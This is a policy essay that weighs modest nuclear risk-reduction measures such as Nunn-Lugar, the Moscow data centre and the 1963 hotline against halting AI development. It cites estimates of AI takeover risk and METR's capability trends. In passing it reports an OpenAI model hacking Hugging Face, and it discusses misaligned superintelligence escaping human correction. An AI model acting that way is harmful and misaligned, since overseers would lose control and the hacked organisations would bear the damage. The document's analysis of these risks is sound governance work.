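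Better fences and stock records are typical modest measures, but destroying missiles goes further. Not every weapon on the programme's list can be credited to it, because arms control treaties already required many of the cuts. American aid may also have freed Russian money for new weapons. The strongest claim for the programme is that it made dismantling faster and safer when Russia could barely pay its guards. The Harvard study's main contribution was also speed. Open Philanthropy's report concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as quickly.

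By 2012 Russia was richer and less willing to be treated as an aid recipient. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some Russians had called the arrangements for American specialists at military sites humiliating. That October Russia decided not to extend the agreement behind the programme and proposed an equal partnership instead. The agreement expired in June 2013, and a narrower one replaced part of it.

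Most of the remaining work ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. That December, Russian officials told the Americans that Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, would no longer accept their help with security at a number of sites (Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015)). As Kimball recounts, Congress voted the same month to withhold $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for nuclear security work in Russia.

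Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told The World (2015) that Russian leaders could no longer defend a programme that implied their country was weak and needed American help. In the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, he writes that the two countries had completed substantial security upgrades at warhead sites by 2013, but that much of the planned training, testing and maintenance never happened. The programme had begun as an emergency measure and become permanent, but the United States was still the donor and Russia the recipient.

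A more equal arrangement between the United States and Russia would have had practical benefits. In the 1990s Russian experts found a fault in American-supplied software that could make nuclear material disappear from the records, a discovery that helped both countries. Russian officials would also have found an equal partnership easier to defend at home, though Russia's annexation of Crimea would probably still have damaged it.

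### The Joint Data Exchange Center

In January 1995 Russian officers briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Russia's early-warning system was in poor condition, and a false alarm in Moscow could have been as deadly for Americans as for Russians. In September 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share data on missile launches.

The agreement had a weak start. Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* describes minimal preparation within the two governments and cursory negotiation between them. Clinton was facing impeachment, and Yeltsin's health was failing. The talks stopped in spring 1999, when Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

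Russian and American officers then showed they could work together. Many people feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000, so 18 Russian officers spent nearly four weeks watching for missile launches alongside Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado. Steinbruner says both sides found the experience congenial.

In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent centre in Moscow. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) gives the centre's street address, the format for reporting a launch and the languages for the signs. Operations were due to begin a year later. However, the two governments put off the question of taxes and agreed not to start construction until they had settled who would be liable for any damage.

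A year later the building, a former kindergarten, stood abandoned on an overgrown lot, and local teenagers were reportedly drinking there. Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said in 2001 that testing could begin by the end of 2002 if the governments resolved these issues within two months, Fox News reported.

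In June 2008 Jamison was still negotiating in Moscow. A leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), records the discussion. When asked what damage they had in mind, the Americans suggested that a drunken visitor might destroy computer equipment. The Russians provisionally accepted that the two governments would not sue each other, but refused to exempt American contractors from Russian law because they could not justify that to their parliament.

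By then a larger dispute had overtaken the legal one. In 2007 two Russian officials told Arms Control Today that the centre's fate depended on an American plan to put ten missile interceptors in Poland (*U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*). Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev revived the idea of the centre in 2009, but Collina (2010) reported in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* that it still did not exist. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that the governments gave up on the centre after Russia violated the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

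The first failure was in the design, which specified the signs on the walls but left open two questions that could prevent the centre from opening. Ownership was also weak. Russia's defence ministry was responsible for the centre, but in 2008 one of its colonels told the Americans that the tax provisions were a matter for the finance ministry.

Delay then left the project vulnerable to each new dispute. If a serious dispute has a 15% chance of stopping a project in any year, a project that takes one year to set up has an 85% chance of opening, while one that takes ten years has about a 20% chance.

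The dispute over missile defence might have ended plans for the centre anyway, and if it had opened, Moscow could have closed it in 2007 or 2014. But the 1988 agreement on notice of missile launches has survived the same disputes. It has six short articles and needed no new building, because the two countries' risk reduction centres had already opened. Clinton and Yeltsin could have chosen something similar. Their 1998 statement provided for each country to send data to the other's existing warning centre, and mentioned a shared building only as a possibility.

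The loss may have been modest. Steinbruner expected the centre to help a little in normal times but doubted its value in a confrontation. Each country would have shared only filtered data, and officers who already distrusted the other side might have wondered what it was leaving out.

### Whether a crisis opens the way

Some advocates of AI regulation argue that governments adopt strong measures only after people have felt the harm. London's deadly smog of 1952 led to Britain's Clean Air Act, and birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide led to stricter testing of medicines. On this view, campaigners should have their proposals ready and publicise the incidents that best support them.

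The Moscow hotline fits this argument well. The United States and the Soviet Union had both included a direct link in disarmament proposals before October 1962 but had made little progress. After the Cuban missile crisis they moved the idea into separate talks and reached agreement in less than eight months. Nunn and Lugar also already had a study when the Soviet Union began to collapse. After the Norwegian rocket scare, by contrast, the two presidents took more than three and a half years to agree even on a general statement.

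These examples favour preparation, but people remember the disasters that led to laws and tend to forget the ones that did not. Attention also fades. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying dangerously low over an American aircraft carrier. Alberque and colleagues say the crash led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but formal negotiations did not begin until October 1971. After the Covid-19 pandemic, many people were angrier about lockdowns than about poor preparation, and governments reversed some of their own measures.

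A crisis can also produce a showy response. After a run of incidents in 2026, AI company leaders signed a safety accord with President Trump that had no means of enforcement. Such a response may still be a useful first step. In a brief review of historical cases, Dickens found that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not, though there were examples of the opposite.

Who suffers the harm probably matters as well. When an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the victim was another AI company, and most people noticed no difference. A similar attack on a hospital or an airport would have put far more pressure on legislators. But nobody should count on such a warning, particularly with nuclear weapons, where the event that gets everyone's attention could be the catastrophe itself.

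Low cost can partly make up for the lack of a crisis to prompt action. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, before many people had felt any harm. One important reason was that industry had found affordable substitutes. This is encouraging for modest measures, which are cheap by definition, but low cost is not always enough. American companies that make synthetic DNA have supported a legal duty to screen orders for dangerous sequences, but by August 2026 a bill to require screening had spent seven months in a congressional committee without a vote.

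### Whether dullness helps or hurts

The screening bill suggests that a measure can stall without serious opposition, just because other business seems more urgent. There is little systematic evidence on how often this happens. The joint warning centre is a better example than the senators who wanted a sound bite, who were not bored but worried about explaining aid to a former enemy. Steinbruner notes that the constituencies of the two security bureaucracies were not insisting on the centre, so officials faced no consequences for neglecting it.

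Evidence from donors is also ambiguous. In rough estimates from a few years ago, Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge told 80,000 Hours that philanthropists had been giving about $47 million a year to nuclear work, and that this would fall to about $32 million after the MacArthur Foundation, the largest funder, left the field. At the lower rate, the $500 million grant imagined in the 2024 expert survey would equal nearly 16 years of philanthropic funding for the whole field.

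One foundation's departure shows how much the field depended on a single institution, but not that donors in general find nuclear risk dull. The consequences could appear late, since the meetings MacArthur funded around 1991 proved useful only when the Soviet Union began to collapse. With less money, researchers will have fewer detailed plans ready for the next such moment.

The opposite view is that low visibility protects a measure because nobody campaigns against a technical fix. The American and Soviet navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement themselves, and Alberque and colleagues think it may have survived because this partly sheltered it from politics. Its annual review has taken place every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014. Time reports that the American nuclear risk reduction centre also works out of sight, in a windowless room. Visibility hurt Nunn–Lugar in Russia, where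 it became a symbol of national weakness.

A measure that gets little public attention has few people to defend it. American and Russian officials signed a declaration ending most of their nuclear security work on 16 December 2014, according to Bellona. The public learned of it only about a month later, when the Boston Globe broke the story, which was too late to influence the decision.

Low visibility therefore seems to help most once a measure is running, if it costs little and the professionals who operate it have their own reasons to keep it. It hurts measures that still need a new law, a building or an annual funding vote. It may be best to launch a measure publicly and then run it quietly, while publishing enough information for outsiders to notice if the work stops. The US Navy does part of this by posting its instructions for the Incidents at Sea Agreement online, where other navies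 can copy them.

### Signs of a measure that exists only on paper

A measure that shows all four of these signs probably does not work, but any one sign alone can be misleading. The Moscow hotline, for example, has no full public record of use, although its operators test it constantly.

- There are no tests. The joint warning centre was supposed to begin with a trial period of up to 100 days. If a test date passes and nobody sets another, the project has probably stalled.
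- Nobody can name the operator. A ministry or a "working group" is too vague. There should be an office with a duty roster, and its head should be able to settle disputes with other departments.
- It has no budget line. Members of Congress could follow threat reduction from one annual request to the next and see when the money fell. A promise to fund something from general resources gives them nothing to follow.
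- There is no published record of use. Where the details have to stay secret, a yearly count of messages, inspections or completed repairs is enough.

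## Judging whether modest measures are enough

Even a crisis line with a duty roster, a budget and daily tests leaves the nuclear missiles in place. People who argue about whether that is acceptable often conflate three claims: that modest measures help, that they are the best next step, and that they are enough. A person can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

### A century of risk

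The median expert in the 2024 survey gave a 5% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045. If the risk were 5% in every twenty-year period, the risk over a century would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The same experts expected all six general policies together to halve the risk. At 2.5% per period, the risk over a century would be about 12%.

If a catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people, cutting its probability by 11 percentage points saves more than a million lives in expectation. But the remaining 12% risk is about one in eight, and few people would accept those odds for a nuclear power station. With the superforecasters' 1% as the starting point, the risk over a century would be about 5%, and halving it would leave 2.5%.

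The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which it surely won't. The table shows how much this matters.

| Risk in each twenty-year period | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 23% | 72% |
| 2.5% throughout | 12% | 47% |
| 2.5% for twenty years, then 5% again | 21% | 72% |
| 5% at first, then half as much in each later period | 9% | 10% |

A package of measures that halved the risk for twenty years and then lapsed would lower the century's risk by only about two percentage points. Such a lapse is a realistic worry, since New START's inspections lasted about nine years. If every generation halved the risk it inherited, the total risk would stay below 10% no matter how many generations followed. Over the long run, whether a cut in risk lasts and makes another one easier therefore matters more than its initial size.

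### Abolition, deterrence and stabilised competition

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, forbids its members to have nuclear weapons. Its first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a message to the conference that only eliminating nuclear weapons entirely can guarantee that nobody will use them again, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

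Many of the treaty's supporters distrust risk reduction because it can make permanent arsenals look acceptable. A government that has a hotline and well-guarded warheads can present itself as a responsible owner and put off disarmament indefinitely. Members of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty tend to agree that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament, but Maren Vieluf, writing for the European Leadership Network, finds a mismatch between their words and actions. She thinks some states misuse risk reduction to keep deterrence credible. In December 2021 the five nuclear-armed states in that treaty issued a joint paper on reducing strategic risks. Two months later one of them, Russia, invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

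Vieluf still wants more hotlines and risk reduction centres, as steps towards disarmament. The ban treaty's members also promised dialogue with states outside it, so they do not oppose every limited step. Their own practical progress has been limited too. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments at the conference agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

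Defenders of deterrence dispute the goal itself. They think fear of nuclear war has kept the great powers from fighting each other since 1945, and that some risk has to remain for the fear to work. The strength of this argument depends heavily on how many people a nuclear war would kill. Suppose a world war without nuclear weapons would kill 70 million people, roughly the toll of the Second World War. A 23% chance per century of a nuclear catastrophe that kills 10 million people amounts to 2.3 million expected deaths. Abolition would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of such a world war by more than about three percentage points. If the nuclear war would kill 1 billion people, the expected deaths rise to 230 million, and abolition would be worthwhile even if it led to three world wars.

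Abolition might also not last. Thomas Schelling warned in 2009 that countries in a disarmed world would have plans to rebuild their weapons quickly, so a serious crisis could become a race to rearm first. On that view, disarmament would replace the current nuclear risk with another whose size is unknown.

Most modest measures do not threaten deterrence. Deterrence depends on dangers that a leader's own actions would create, so repairing a faulty chip in a warning computer does not weaken it. Crisis lines are more debatable because of risk compensation, in which leaders who feel safer may take more risks.

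George Perkovich, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2025 that the practical path is stabilised competition, in which rivals keep their arsenals and go on competing but accept limits and habits that make a war less likely. His judgement about what is available is hard to fault, since the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen produced only a promise of dialogue. But a century of stable competition at half of today's risk would still have the 12% chance of catastrophe calculated above. Stabilised competition is therefore much more convincing as a plan for the next twenty years than as a permanent arrangement.

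### What followed the 1963 hotline

Supporters of small steps often point to 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline on 20 June, and on 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The small step appears to have led to a larger one within seven weeks.

However, the hotline did not open until 30 August, so nobody could have used it to negotiate the treaty. Test-ban talks had also been going on since 1958. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting agreements, and that fear probably led to both the hotline and the treaty, rather than one leading to the other. At most, the hotline talks showed each side that the other could still finish a negotiation.

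President Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests as well. But the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year to tell small underground tests from earthquakes. The Soviets offered two or three, and the Americans wanted at least seven. They settled for banning the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

The partial ban may have made a full one harder to get. Much of the public's anger had been about radioactive fallout, which was turning up in milk and children's teeth. Once testing moved underground, the fallout declined and so did the protests. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States carried out well over half of its 1,054 tests after signing. A comprehensive treaty was not ready until 1996 and has still not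 taken effect. The number of warheads worldwide roughly doubled between 1963 and the mid-1980s.

Larger agreements did follow the partial test ban. States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and in 1972 the superpowers limited their missile launchers and missile defences. Deep cuts came only after 1987, when Soviet policy had changed. Nobody can tell how much the ban hastened or delayed these agreements, but it benefited children either way by reducing the contamination in their milk.

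The 1963 partial test ban supports neither the view that small steps naturally grow into large ones nor the view that they prevent them. But it does suggest checking whether a measure would weaken demand for stronger ones. The ban removed the visible harm that had been driving demand for a full ban, but left the weapons programmes running. An AI safety accord could also weaken demand for further action if it reassured the public without changing how companies train their models. Incident reports and independent tests are less likely to have this effect, because they tend to give people new reasons to ask for more.

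### The case for halting AI development

Some AI researchers believe that only a halt to AI development, or a strong international agreement to slow it, would be enough. Their main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. If such a system pursued goals its developers had not intended, people might permanently lose the power to correct it. Regulators normally tighten the rules after an accident, but after this one nobody might be able to. Audits and incident reports would then have worked well for earlier failures but not for the most serious one.

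*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, describes four possible futures and favours "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries first build the ability to stop dangerous AI development and then use it. According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, this strategy depends on fewer conditions than the others and has several ways of succeeding. That is a good reason to take it seriously, but how likely each condition is to be met matters as well as how many there are. A plan that needs one condition with a 5% chance of being met is less likely to succeed than a plan that needs five independent conditions with a 60% chance each, since all five would be met about 8% of the time.

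The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario that recommends a slower route rather than predicting one. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the aim as about a decade of slower and more transparent development. Researchers would use the time to learn how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and governments would use it to spread the benefits and keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

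Critics dispute the premise of Plan A more often than the plan itself. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the scenario so implausible that he struggles to know where to start. He sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. If Lee is right, a decade's delay would mean giving up a great deal, including new medicines, to avoid a danger that ordinary safeguards could handle.

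The agreement might also collapse. If chip factories kept working and researchers kept finding better methods during the pause, a race that restarted in 2035 would be faster than one that had never stopped. This would do the most harm if slow growth in computing power would otherwise have kept AI progress gradual. An agreement could reduce the danger by limiting the number of chips as well as their use, though that would make it even harder to negotiate. The extra years of safety research would also offset some of the danger.

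### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to quantify what different levels of effort would achieve. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks scenarios by how hard governments and companies try to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, reports Greenblatt's later revision.

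| Scenario | Takeover risk, October 2025 | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan E: almost no dedicated effort | 75% | not reported |
| Plan D: about ten people in each company work on safety measures | 45% | 45% |
| Plan A: a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown | 7% | 19% |

The essay describes Plan D as roughly today's world. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 84% under the original figures, and would still cut it by 58% under the revised ones.

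On these estimates, modest measures alone would leave a large risk. If a package of audits, tests and incident reports cut the risk under Plan D by a quarter, as much as nuclear experts expected from their favourite single measure, the risk would still be about 34%. Even halving it would leave 22.5%, which is higher than the revised estimate for Plan A. Much of the benefit of an agreement comes from the extra time it allows for safety work. Under Plan D, a small team has to finish that work before a competitor releases the next model, and audits cannot give the team another five years.

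At the lower end of the scale, however, the estimates favour modest measures. Moving from Plan E to Plan D cuts the risk by 30 percentage points, while moving from Plan D to the revised Plan A cuts it by 26. If the estimate for Plan E still stands, adding a small team with a limited share of a company's computers reduces the risk slightly more than going on to add the international agreement. Some of the 30 points may reflect the kind of company that would set up such a team, but staffing one is a very modest measure. Greenblatt recommended working mainly on Plans C and D, the more achievable scenarios.

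The choice also depends on how much an advocate can raise each policy's chance of adoption. By the revised figures, a campaign that raised the chance of Plan A by two percentage points would lower the overall risk by about 0.5 points. A campaign that raised the chance of a modest package by ten points would do about as well if the package cut the 45% risk by about five points. Someone who thinks an American–Chinese agreement is almost impossible should therefore prefer the modest package, even if they accept Greenblatt's estimates.

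These estimates are all one person's judgements, and his figure for the best scenario nearly tripled within about a year. The CeSIA essay puts little weight on the exact numbers and relies on their direction. It also points out that each step between Plan D and Plan A is a worthwhile improvement, so the world does not have to jump straight from one to the other.

### Steady institutional work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that disaster can be avoided without halting AI development. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI's effects to arrive gradually for similar reasons, which would give institutions time to notice failures and respond. They therefore favour measures that build resilience, such as incident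 reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against misuse. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those developers failed.

Modest measures could be nearly enough in a world where no single failure would be final. They would not be enough if one system could do irreversible damage before anyone could respond.

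People on both sides can agree that companies are neglecting obvious precautions. The CeSIA essay cites ratings of companies' risk management by SaferAI, a non-profit. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, while a company that adopted every best practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59%. The essay also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. He once thought that preventing misalignment would take brilliant new insights. He now thinks about 40 fairly easy things would deal with much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will do.

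Audits and enforceable rules could close the gap between 35% and 59% without any new invention, which is a reason to adopt them. The remaining gap, from 59% to 100%, shows how far today's methods fall short. Neither gap in the scorecard can be converted into a probability of catastrophe, though, since the missing items might be the ones that matter least.

### How much time there is

Gradual improvement works only if institutions can keep up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The SAFE proposal in Congress would delay most of its measures by 18 months, and at that rate the length would double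 five times in that period. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so by then they would manage tasks of up to 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time work.

The trend has held up fairly well under scrutiny. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The estimated length of the tasks models can complete was less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift it by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, though, an error of that size would change when a given ability arrives by only a little over four months. METR's (2026) January estimate was slower, with a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023, but even that rate would mean an 18-fold increase in 18 months.

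A model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous, because most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that he wanted much more work of this kind.

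Even so, slow adoption in the wider economy gives less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument needs, because AI companies adopt their own models faster than anyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Research done by AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

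Political attention is growing too, but more slowly. According to the CeSIA essay, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities, and the number was doubling about every 5.5 months. The author counted only about three who would push for safety even if it hurt their own interests.

This speed is a problem for every proposal that needs a negotiation. The American and Soviet governments took less than eight months to agree on a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, which at this speed would be time for about two doublings. Four years passed between the bomber crash of 1968 and the Incidents at Sea Agreement, or about 13 doublings, a factor of roughly 10,000. A treaty to halt AI would probably take longer to negotiate than a reporting rule, but once in force it would slow down the technology that regulators are trying to catch up with. An audit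 law would not slow it down, so legislators need to plan for models far more capable than the ones they know.

Delay weakens some modest measures less than others. A test of whether a model can complete a certain hacking task may be useless within a year, but a duty to report break-ins or a staffed hotline between Washington and Beijing stays useful whatever the models can do.

### Who disputes what

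| Position | Modest measures help | They are the best next step | They are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty | Yes, unless they make arsenals look acceptable | Only as steps towards elimination | No |
| Defenders of nuclear deterrence | Yes against accidents; less clearly where they make confrontation safer | Usually | Often yes, since some risk has to remain |
| Supporters of stabilised competition | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
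| Supporters of an AI halt or slowdown | Some do | Only if they make a halt easier | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes | Yes | Largely, if institutions keep improving |

Hardly anyone disputes that well-chosen modest measures help. Even Pelopidas and Egeland accept that, but on OUPblog they call the search for "a nuclear politics without politics" vain. In such a politics, consensus on small measures would let governments avoid arguing over whether to keep nuclear weapons.

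The claim that modest measures are enough is the weakest of the three. For nuclear weapons, it requires accepting something like a 12% risk per century, or believing that the true risk is far lower than the median expert thinks. For AI, it requires believing that no failure will be both sudden and irreversible. That may be true, but nobody has shown it, and AI is improving so quickly that regulators have less time to find out than they had with earlier technologies.

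The disagreement is about the next step, and it is narrower than it sounds, because a halt would need some of the same capabilities as ordinary regulation. Before governments could enforce a halt, they would need to know where the large data centres are, and they would need inspectors who can enter them and staff who can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. The CeSIA essay argues that basic verification methods are already good enough to start with, which is a fair claim about declared data centres.

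A register of large data centres and a testing institute with legal access to unreleased models would therefore suit both a government that expects to need a halt and one that hopes never to use it. An accord without inspectors or penalties is a worse choice for either government, since it would leave them nothing to build on if the warnings proved right.
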